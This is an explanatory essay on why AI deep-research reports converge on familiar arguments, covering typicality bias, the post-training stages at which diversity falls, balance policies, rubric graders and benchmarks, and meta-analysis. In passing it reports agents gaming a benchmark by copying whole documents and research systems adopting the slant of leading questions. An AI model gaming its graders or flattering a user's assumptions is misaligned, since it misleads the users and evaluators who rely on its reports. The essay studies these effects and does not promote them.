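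Training then looks for the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. The typicality term in the reward turns into an extra power of the original probability, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p}$ equals $p^{\alpha/\beta}$. The trained model's probabilities are therefore

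$$p_{\text{trained}} \propto p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \times e^{q/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This rescaling removes the noise because it is the same for every answer to a question.

Suppose a base model attributes rising income inequality to technology 50% of the time, to trade 30% and to weaker unions 20%, and the three answers are equally good. If α equals β, the power is two. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. Weaker unions now come up about half as often, although no rater thought that explanation worse. At a power of five, technology would come up about 92% of the time and weaker unions less than 1%.

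However, the formula applies to exact wordings, while readers' complaints about reports concern their arguments. Suppose the base model has ten wordings of the technology answer, each with a 5% probability, and only one wording of each of the other answers. Squaring the probability of each wording and rescaling the results to total 100% gives technology 16%, trade 58% and unions 26%. The most common argument becomes the least common because its probability was spread over ten wordings. Typicality bias should therefore favor stock phrases quite reliably, but it favors common arguments only if they also have common wordings.

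### Testing for the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* mainly tested for a preference for typical answers using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, so rated correctness couldn't explain which one people found more helpful. Raters tended to favour the more typical answer. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

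The researchers also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't control for quality, and good answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the four datasets, so those ratings don't show what people like.

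Even the HelpSteer test can't fully separate taste from quality. One of two equally correct answers can still be clearer or better organized. Clear writing is probably also more typical, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for readable text.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. If β is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, and an α of 0.003 would give a power of 1.03. Applied to the shares in the earlier example, the first power would give technology 97% and the second just over 50%. The test is good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, but it doesn't measure how much of the sameness in AI writing comes from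 that preference.

### One score for raters who disagree

Preference training can also favour balanced answers when raters have no preference for familiar text. In their review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note that a reward model trained on people with different criteria in effect ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every rival it beats on each voter's list. An option that no voter ranks low can therefore beat one that many voters rank first.

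Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question of whether American income inequality has soared. Forty prefer a firm yes, forty prefer a firm no, and twenty prefer the balanced answer, "it depends on the measure". Everyone who prefers a firm answer ranks the balanced one second, and the other twenty split evenly between yes and no for second place. The balanced answer then wins 60% of its comparisons with each firm answer, while each firm answer wins an average of 45% of its comparisons.

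Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a difference in reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the base model gives each answer a third of the time and β is again 0.1, training makes the balanced answer about 58 times ($e^{4.05}$) as likely as either of the other two. The model would give it 97% of the time, although only a fifth of the raters liked it best.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that partisans would settle for the balanced answer. If most people found hedging more annoying than a firm answer they disagreed with, the balanced answer would lose. The example is imaginary, and "it depends on the measure" may well be the best reply to this question. But it shows how training on raters' opinions can produce the kind of compromise a committee would write, even when every rater answers honestly.

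### The stage at which variety falls

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from their scores. If typicality bias were the main cause of sameness, most of the loss of variety should occur during preference training. Findings from 2026 studies conflict on whether it does.

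To find out, researchers need a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish these copies. They compared three versions that started from the same base model with 7 billion parameters. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested topics, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using embeddings. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

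| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons step by step before it answers, lost most of its variety while imitating 2.3 million examples from just two other AI models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but more in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the name of the method. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from a copy of Think that had already lost variety, so its 38% combines a loss with a partial recovery.

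The Think version lost the most variety on tasks where perspectives matter. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the variety of its answers fell by 78%. Those answers still contradicted one another fairly often, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or inconsistency. The Instruct version's answers did so less, so its positions seem to have converged along with its phrasing.

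After training, Think used a much wider range of words in its stories, but the stories became more alike in meaning. Measuring vocabulary alone would have wrongly suggested that the model's writing had become more varied.

Some of this loss does users no harm, because post-training also removes wrong answers, which can differ from one another in endless ways. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, the share of the decline that remained ranged from 38% on one set of programming problems to 83% on a test of following instructions. An AI judge also preferred the trained models' more uniform stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A disputed question has no answer key, so we can't easily tell whether training has removed an error or a minority view.

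Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a steadier decline in the older OLMo-2. They told models to choose between options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked 200 times. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the instruction. It averaged 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Human raters can't be the only cause, because the error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between a Mistral base model and a version that, according to its developer's public description, had supervised fine-tuning but no training on human feedback.

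GPT-4o chose A in all 200 attempts at the 70–30 task. It picked 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. But when the researchers asked it to describe the probabilities instead of acting on them, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The improvement was smaller for opinion surveys, where asking once for the spread of American opinion came about twice as close to real survey results as adding up the answers of 100 imagined respondents. A model may therefore be able to describe how experts are divided and still give the same expert's answer every time.

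Other work does point to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study which found that variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell after preference training. It also cites research that traced a stock story pattern, with a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The model had seen the cliché in its training examples, so raters need not have preferred it. Skobelev and colleagues mention an earlier study in which training on human feedback made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to following instructions.

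Some of the disagreement must come from using different measures, since picking a random number is a very different task from summarizing an article. But the results for Olmo 3 alone show that two versions of one model can lose variety at different stages. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes, and the choice of example answers looks at least as important.

### Models that vary too much

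A model can also be more varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues, writing in September 2026, compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match:

$$R = \frac{\text{chance that two model answers match}}{\text{chance that two human answers match}}$$

*R* is 1 when the model is as varied as people, higher when it is too uniform, and lower when it is too varied. If people give the three explanations of inequality in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability that two people chosen at random give the same one is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises this probability to 0.50, so *R* is about 1.3.

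The researchers tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform on these problems, and both Qwen models were too varied, with typical ratios as low as 0.74.

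More training on human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they had started above or below it. After about 3,000 survey answers, every model was within 10% of that level on every survey. After only a small amount of training, however, the Qwen model that had started near the human level became more than twice as uniform as people on one survey before it recovered.

These models are far smaller than those behind commercial deep-research systems, and answering a multiple-choice survey is very different from writing a report. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that language models inherently give uniform answers. It leaves open how much variety their reports should have. Survey answers can be matched to a known population, but there is no agreed population of reports on income inequality, and a reader who wants good arguments may not want them in proportion to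 how many people hold them.

### Balance as a policy

Developers also want balance for its own sake. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

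*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The passage is about users' wishes and society's future choices, but a model that learned the principle too broadly might also avoid drawing conclusions in research reports. For example, it might leave readers to work out which estimate of inequality the evidence favors, even though telling them wouldn't decide anything on their behalf.

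Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. Earlier versions were more direct about disputed subjects. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that one of them had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". The article also called OpenAI either naive or disingenuous for implying that important context can be separated from controversy.

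OpenAI also tests its models for political bias. In October 2025 it published research with the stated goal that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". According to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a model is marked down if it acts as if it has political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers only one side of a contested topic. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The third criterion matters most for research reports, because the easiest way to avoid one-sided coverage is to add a paragraph for the other side.

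Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue. An approach based on character presumably leaves more to the model's judgment about when a question calls for balance. That could make reports either bolder or more cautious, depending on what the model has learned to treat as good character.

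### The case for even-handedness

A single AI model answers questions for many millions of people, and a slight lean in one direction could affect all of them without their noticing. An opinionated newspaper columnist has far fewer readers, and they usually know where the columnist stands. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI argues that control of AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. A company that decided which side its model took in every public dispute would have much of that control.

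In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, expects AI systems to become the main way people learn about politics and cites research showing that they already influence it. Accuracy alone does not protect readers, because a writer can mislead them using only true facts. Stray proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side should approve of it.

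Suppose 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of a first answer, while 70% of each side approve of a second. The second is better by Stray's definition, even though the first pleases nearly as many people overall. People can approve of an answer they disagree with as long as they feel it treats their view fairly, so a report could in principle reach a firm conclusion and still meet the definition.

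Equal approval may be hard to achieve in practice, because people are less likely to think a report is fair when it goes against their side. If only 20% of one side would approve of any report that mentions the evidence against them, a report that mentions it can get equal approval only by lowering its approval on the other side to 20%. The definition also applies only to controversial topics, and someone has to decide which topics those are.

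Another argument for even-handedness is that leading questions can sway deep-research systems. The bottled-water reports supported whichever side the question assumed. If the same systems were trained to take firmer positions, they might give people a more forceful version of what they already believed.

### When balance spreads to settled questions

Whether the United States should tax the rich more depends partly on values, so an AI system has good reason not to choose for the reader. But how much the richest 1%'s share of income has risen after taxes is a question of fact, although a difficult one. A writer can conclude that one estimate is better than another while staying neutral on tax policy.

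Critics of even-handed training worry that models don't distinguish contested political questions from questions that evidence can answer. A model that learns from examples about abortion or gun control to set out both sides and stop might do the same when a user asks whether a merger paid off, or which of two forecasts has the better record. The reasons for staying neutral on politics don't apply to those questions. Where the evidence clearly favors one side, equal treatment also misinforms readers by suggesting that experts are evenly divided.

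The evidence for such spillover is mixed. The reports comparing Microsoft and Alphabet were balanced when the prompt stated no priority, even though the comparison isn't politically sensitive. AI essays also took strong stances somewhat less often than human essays did. But most of the deep-research products that Venkit and colleagues tested usually gave one-sided answers to leading questions about contested policies. A model with a strong general habit of giving both sides would not have done that. It seems more likely that the models give balanced answers to neutral questions and adopt the slant of leading ones.

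Researchers could test for spillover properly by training two copies of a model, with examples of political even-handedness in the training data of only one and no other difference, and then asking both about mergers and medicines. The studies described here include no such experiment.

### From short answers to research reports

Typicality bias and balance policies could plausibly shape deep-research reports, but neither has been shown to do so. The evidence for typicality bias comes from ratings of chatbot answers. In a deep-research system, the probability *p* in the formula depends on the question and everything else the writing model is given, which may be many pages of notes. A sentence about an obscure study can be very improbable when the model is given only the question, but quite probable when its notes describe the study. The bias might therefore push a report toward the majority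 view in its sources, or merely toward familiar wording.

Deep-research models get further training on research tasks, often with rubrics instead of people's choices between answers. This extra training could strengthen or weaken the effects of earlier training, and the studies of Olmo don't cover it.

Typicality bias should produce a common answer, which may be very firm, while a policy of balance should produce several answers without choosing between them. In The Economist's example, the system treated it as a given that inequality had soared, which looks more like typicality bias. The comparisons of Microsoft and Alphabet look more like the result of a policy of balance.

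The published Olmo models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could have the model from each stage of training write a report from the same notes, including one well-argued minority view, and record how often that view appeared in the report and whether the report took a side. They would probably have to start with the model from supervised fine-tuning, because a base model has only learned to continue raw text and is unlikely to write a usable report.

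## What graders and benchmarks reward

To improve a system that writes reports, developers need to tell good reports from bad ones. Expert grading is slow. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took about an hour and a half to grade each deep-research report, while AI judges cost between 50 cents and a dollar per report. AI judges therefore do much of the grading, usually with a rubric. Developers use the scores to rank systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, and can also use them to choose which answers a model learns to imitate.

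Most of these schemes score whether a report covers what it should, is clear, and cites sources that support its claims. Some also score insight, but their definitions of it differ considerably.

### From a task to a score

Han and colleagues, most of whom work at LG AI Research, started from 50 very hard exam questions with short answers. Experts turned each question into a request for a report and removed anything that gave the answer away.

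One task is to write a report on value iteration, a method for finding the best decisions when each choice affects later ones. The method starts with a guess about how valuable each situation is and improves it in rounds. The report has to explain when the guesses converge geometrically, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion, such as 10%, in every round. It also has to cover where convergence may fail and what questions remain open.

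An expert then listed 12 things an adequate report on this task must contain, including a proof that each round brings any two sets of guesses closer together, a derivation of the rate of convergence, and at least one example in which geometric convergence fails. Another expert from the same field checked the list.

The AI judge, GPT-5.2, receives the request, the report, the expert's list and a rubric of 101 items that is the same for every task. It scores each item from 1 to 10 and gives a short reason. The rubric has 66 items on coverage (whether something is there) and 35 on quality (how well it is done). The criterion for introductions, for example, has one coverage item and three quality items. If the judge gives 8 for coverage and 5, 6 and 7 for quality, the quality scores average 6, and the criterion score is the average of 8 and 6, which is 7. Further averaging produces scores for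 five dimensions, such as analytical soundness and structural coherence.

A separate program scores two more dimensions by extracting the report's claims and checking them against its sources. Some of its measures are simple counts. If *N* references support the report's claims, the score for the number of references is

$$\min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{4} \right\rfloor + 1,\; 10\right)$$

A report that builds a close argument from ten good references scores 3 out of 10 after rounding down, and a report needs 37 references for full marks. Another measure is the share of claims that rest on outside evidence. A conclusion that the writer works out from the evidence lowers this share because it counts only toward the total number of claims.

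The overall score is the average of the seven dimensions, so analytical soundness counts for no more than format and style. The deep-research systems scored between 7.1 and 7.5 for format and style, but only 4.7 to 5.6 for analytical soundness.

Searching didn't improve the analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.70 for analytical soundness when it reasoned without searching, 5.14 with web search and 5.31 as a deep-research system. The other models with comparable results also did worse when they searched. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument. However, exam subjects such as value iteration appear in textbooks, so the models were probably trained on much of the material and had less to gain from searching than on a current question.

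### What counts as insight

The seven dimensions have 25 subdivisions. None is insight or originality, though a good original argument could still raise the score for reasoning. One subdivision, perspective balance, measures whether a report includes opposing views "without bias toward a specific position". A report can meet that standard and still reach a firm conclusion, but adding a paragraph for the other side is an easier way to satisfy a judge.

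*DRBench* (2025) scores insight, but uses the word for a fact that the agent was supposed to find. Its 100 tasks are about invented companies, including a supermarket chain called Lee's Market. The relevant facts are hidden in emails, chats, spreadsheets and other files, among a lot of irrelevant material. The instructions for generating these "insights" specified answers of 5 to 12 words that contain figures.

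One expected insight is that 85% of Lee's Market's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. An agent using a Llama model reported the 85% and added that it gave the company a solid foundation for personalized marketing. The agent scored zero because it left out the date. An agent using GPT-5 included the date and got full credit. The date matters in a business report, but the Llama agent got no credit for trying to interpret the figure.

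An insight that matches nothing on the list also earns nothing. The paper says that judging whether such an insight is useful would be subjective and hard to automate. In early tests, several agents could find nearly everything on the list by copying whole documents. To prevent this, the judge reads only as many of a report's insights as there are on the list, plus five. A report can therefore include five unlisted insights without losing points, but any more that come early can push expected ones past the cutoff and lower the score. The paper acknowledges that this limits its ability to "reward legitimate novel insight discovery".

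*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines an insightful report as one that goes beyond compiling information, presents "fresh analytical viewpoints" and argues for them well. This definition is much closer to what disappointed readers want. An AI judge scores insight from 0 to 4, and the averages for four commercial systems ranged from 2.96 for Perplexity to 3.38 for Qwen. These scores seem to suggest that a lack of insight is not a serious problem.

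But the judge scores each report without comparing it with others, so ten systems could all offer the same "fresh" viewpoint on American inequality and each get full marks. The score therefore does little to address the complaint that reports resemble one another.

Fan and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came close to those of three experts on 120 reports, all written by Qwen's system. The judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points, more than the 0.42-point gap between the best and worst systems on insight. Averaging over 100 reports removes some of this error, but not a consistent preference for one style. Some of the researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which system is most insightful.

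The rubric in Wang and colleagues' financial study is built from questions that several analysts had addressed, so it falls between a fixed list of facts and a general impression.

### Six graders and two kinds of argument

Kim and colleagues tested whether automatic graders prefer common arguments. They used 102 of the newspaper debates in which some essays shared a main argument with another essay and others did not. They compared these two groups separately among the human essays and among the AI essays written with a request for variety.

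Two of the six graders were reward models trained on people's preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM. Two were standard procedures for using a language model as a judge, MT-Bench and WildBench. Another was an AI judge that scored 15 aspects of argument quality, and the last was a reward model trained on preferences in creative writing. The percentages are shares of debates:

| Grader | Common argument beats unique one, human essays | Common argument beats unique one, AI essays | AI essay beats human essay with the same argument |
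|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
| WildBench | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| MT-Bench | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

All six graders favored the common argument in both sets of essays. The creative-writing model favored it 59.3% of the time in human essays, the only result close enough to 50% to be plausibly due to chance. The preference remained when the graders saw only the main arguments, so it doesn't come just from better prose. The reward models may have learned it from raters who lean toward familiar text.

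The last column comes from a separate comparison of 550 pairs of essays, in which a human essay and an AI essay made the same main argument. Five of the six graders strongly preferred the AI essay, and both general reward models did so in every debate. The sixth grader, the creative-writing model, had no clear preference. Training on the other five graders' scores may therefore reinforce the way AI essays are written as well as the arguments they make.

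None of this shows that the graders were wrong, because the study didn't measure how good the arguments were. It also counted a debate the same whether the common argument won narrowly or easily. When several invited writers independently make the same argument, that is some evidence for it. To test whether the graders undervalue good rare arguments, researchers would need to have subject experts rate the arguments, then compare the graders' scores for common and rare arguments that the experts rated equally.

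### When the rubric becomes the reward

A rubric turns into a training reward once a judge's verdicts are added up:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the report meets requirement *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is that requirement's weight. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several reports on the same question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

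Suppose a rubric for the question about American inequality has ten equally weighted requirements, such as giving the latest figures and discussing technology, trade and unions. One report meets nine. Another meets seven and uses the remaining space to explain that the estimates disagree because some leave out taxes and benefits. If the rubric doesn't mention that explanation, the first report gets a reward of 0.9 and the second gets 0.7. Training then favors the first report, although many readers would learn more from the second. Adding the explanation to the first report wouldn't change its reward, so the explanation lowers the reward only if it displaces something on the list.

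Adding the explanation to the rubric doesn't always put the second report ahead. With eleven equally weighted requirements, the first report still scores higher, 9/11 to 8/11. If the explanation counts three times as much as any other requirement, the second scores higher, 10/13 to 9/13. But the person who writes the rubric has to know about the explanation in advance, so the rubric won't list a truly new insight.

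The example is invented, but developers do train models this way. OpenAI trained its deep-research model using rubrics for the open-ended tasks, though it hasn't published them. Shao, Asai and colleagues trained another system, DR Tulu, by reinforcement learning with "evolving rubrics". A rubric that changes during training could in principle include points nobody listed at the start.

Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in more detail in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*. They had their agent answer 1,000 questions 20 times each. OpenAI's o3-mini scored all the answers for clarity and insightfulness, and the answers to half of the questions for factuality too. For each question, the researchers paired the best-scoring answer with the worst, dropped pairs whose scores were close, and trained the model to prefer the better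 answer. This is preference training rather than reinforcement learning on a rubric, with an AI judge in place of human raters.

On 100 new questions, the agent's average clarity score rose from 6.71 to 8.18 and its insightfulness score from 6.52 to 7.50. The training pairs had also differed more in clarity than in insightfulness. The judge, o3-mini, chose the training examples and apparently graded the results too, so the gains show that the agent learned to produce what o3-mini scores highly. They may also reflect real improvement, but the experiment can't confirm that.

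The factuality score also uses a fixed list, measuring how well an answer agrees with ten key points taken from web pages that people clicked on after searching for the question. A correct point that appears on none of those pages adds nothing to the score, so it favors what is already easy to find. The score rose only from 43.4 to 44.3 in training, so in this case it probably did little to make the answers more conventional.

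### Whether AI judges recognize good research

AI judges agree with experts more often when experts tell them what to look for. Han and colleagues took 45 reports, three on each of 15 tasks, and had two experts rate each one. They then measured how often five AI judges chose the same report from a pair as the experts did. With no criteria, the judges agreed with the experts 68% of the time on average. General criteria raised this to 77%, and splitting those criteria into detailed items made little difference (76%). Adding an expert's list of what to look for in each task raised agreement to 84%, above the 79% agreement between the two experts.

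The list makes the judge more reliable, but it also ties the judge's scores more closely to what one expert expected. That tradeoff is reasonable for value iteration, where the essential points are well established. It is riskier for a question whose best answer the expert may not have thought of.

A judge may not notice what a report is missing unless it has a list of expected insights. In a test where OpenAI's deep-research system received all the company files directly, *DRBench* gave its reports 93% for overall quality, a score that included depth of analysis and completeness, but the reports contained only 42% of the expected insights. The judge could assess whether a report was relevant and well organized, but it had no information about what the files contained. It was much more reliable at deciding whether an insight was on the list, where it agreed with human checkers in 91% of 264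 cases.

The five AI judges in Han and colleagues' test also disagreed with one another considerably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.46 with no criteria, 0.33 with detailed rubric items and 0.55 once they also had the expert's list. A report's score therefore depends partly on which model grades it.

Proposals for new research are harder to grade because their results don't exist yet, so nobody can derive a checklist from the answer. An unexpected insight in a report poses the same difficulty. A developer who rewards reports for insight relies on AI models to judge it without the checklist that helped them most.

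### Mathematics has a different grader

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can do the grading. Lean, the best known, checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It needs no list of expected ideas, so a correct proof gets the same credit whether it is strange or familiar.

For some problems, a program can test the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system announced in May 2025, relies on such tests. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

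AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind called it the first improvement on that method in this setting in 56 years. The test rewarded any working method that used fewer multiplications, whether or not an expert would have expected it.

AI models can produce new ideas, at least when someone has posed a precise question and there is a reliable way to reject wrong answers, so the lack of insight in their research reports doesn't prove that they can't. A report on income inequality meets neither condition. Its writer has to decide which claim is worth making, and no program can check whether an interpretation is illuminating. Success in mathematics makes grading a more plausible part of the explanation, though it doesn't show that the same models would write insightful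 reports with better grading.

### The case for rewarding coverage

Many users want coverage. Someone checking a company before a deal needs to know about its debts and lawsuits, and missing one lawsuit could matter more than any original ideas in the report. John Quiggin wanted only the standard view when he was reading up on population theory for a book.

Han and colleagues found that most users of their own deep-research service were not experts in the subject. Many queries were follow-up questions or practical requests, and few resembled requests for an expert academic report. This is one reason they built their benchmark from exam questions instead of user queries.

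Research agents also still miss information that a report needs. In one *DRBench* task, agents had to work out how Lee's Market, a supermarket, could use the US food-safety regulation FSMA 204 to improve safety and customer trust. The company's files didn't cover the regulation, so the agents had to look it up. They searched for broad phrases such as "grocery store customer trust", and none of them found the relevant rules. These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a grader that rewarded an original theory of customer trust over finding the regulation would have served the supermarket badly.

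It is less clear how many users want an original argument. Fan and colleagues sorted more than 150,000 queries to Qwen's deep-research system by topic. Science and technology made up 37.3%, and economics and business 17.2%. But a question about a company's future could fall into the business category whether the user wanted a list of facts or a view that other investors had missed.

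## What this means for AI-written literature reviews

A literature review gathers the studies on a question and sets out what they show together. Systematic reviewers fix their search terms and inclusion rules in advance, while narrative reviewers are freer to choose and interpret studies. Either way, a reviewer has to find the relevant studies, give the better ones more weight, report where they disagree and, if possible, explain why. Doctors and officials often act on a review without reading the studies behind it, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake in any of these steps.

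Reviews are also where the common view deserves the most respect.

### The case for the average

Suppose a treatment really does improve patients' symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare results from different scales. A trial with a standard error of 0.2 will typically miss the true value by about that much, and has a 7% chance of suggesting that the treatment does harm. The average of five such trials has a standard error of

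$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.09$$

and only about one chance in 2,500 of pointing the wrong way. An expert who trusts a favorite trial and ignores the other four gives up most of that protection.

Averaging also keeps a single dissenting paper from getting too much weight. Suppose 20 sound trials test a treatment that works, and each has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. About four of them will miss it, and the chance that all 20 detect it is only 1%. An agent told to find a dissenting paper will therefore nearly always find one, even when the dissent is due to chance. A report that gave that paper as much space as the 16 or so successful trials would mislead its readers.

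All of this assumes that the studies measure the same thing and that their errors are independent.

### Five trials and one misleading average

If five equal-sized trials of a drug find effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, the average effect is 0.24, which isn't close to the result of any trial.

Statisticians call it heterogeneity when the true effect differs from one study to the next. To distinguish it from chance, they compare the spread of the results with the spread that sampling error alone would produce. If *yᵢ* is the result of trial *i*, *ȳ* is the average and *s* is the standard error of each trial, then

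$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \bar{y})^2}{s^2}, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q - (n-1)}{Q}$$

With no heterogeneity, *Q* should come out near *n* − 1, which is 4 for five trials. *I*² estimates how much of the variation goes beyond chance. Three of the results lie 0.24 below the average and two lie 0.36 above it, so the squared differences add up to 0.432. What that means depends on the size of the trials:

| | About 44 patients per trial | About 400 patients per trial |
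|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each trial | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *Q* | 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Chance of this much spread if the true effect is always the same | 31% | about 1 in 100 million |
| *I*² | 17% | 91% |

If the five trials were small, their results could easily be noise around a single true effect, and 0.24 would be a sensible estimate. Noise would be an unlikely explanation if the trials were large, and the average would then have a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.33, which looks precise but contains none of the five results. A random-effects model is more cautious. It allows the true effect to vary between trials, which widens the interval to about −0.05 to 0.53. This removes the false precision, but a doctor still wouldn't know whether to prescribe the drug.

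Now suppose the three trials with no effect used a low dose and the other two used a high dose. A reviewer who notices this can write that the drug works at the high dose and not at the low one, which is more useful than an average, a majority verdict or a list of mixed results.

The dose explanation could still be wrong. A yes-or-no feature with no connection to the results has a 1 in 16 chance of separating these three trials from the other two, because two of the 32 ways to label five trials do so. If the reviewer checks ten unrelated features, such as the country or the source of funding, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

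$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 48\%$$

If a review attributes conflicting trial results to different doses, a careful reviewer would ask whether a dose effect makes biological sense and whether any trial gave both doses to comparable patients. A language model can produce plausible explanations quickly, so a system that rewarded reviews simply for explaining disagreements would get many untested explanations.

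### Conclusions that lose their conditions

A reviewer can only find the dose explanation if the doses are still in the notes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that AI summaries often drop such details. Their paper, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original study supported. For example, a summary would be too broad if it turned "the drug reduced pain in 120 men over 60" into "the drug reduces pain".

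Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency depends on how often the human summaries overgeneralized. If 10% of them did, the AI figure would be about 35%, and if 30% did, it would be about 68%. The AI summaries would then overgeneralize between two and four times as often as the human ones.

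Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

Unlike averaging, this fault can occur with only one source. But it makes averaging or a false consensus more likely later because, as with the inequality studies, an agent can't explain a disagreement once the summaries have dropped the details behind it.

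### Studies that never reach the review

A system can also go wrong earlier, when it searches for papers. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this step using published surveys, which are long reviews of a research field. The researchers sampled 100 surveys from a collection of 678 that had been peer-reviewed. For each one, a language model wrote a request that the survey would answer perfectly, with a matching cutoff date. The instructions also barred the systems from citing the survey itself. The researchers ran the requests in July 2025 and compared the references in the reports with those in the surveys.

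| | OpenAI deep research | Gemini deep research |
|---|---|---|
| References per report | 9.9 | 32.4 |
| Share of these that the survey also cites | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of the survey's references found | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Cited statements that match their source | 78.9% | 72.9% |
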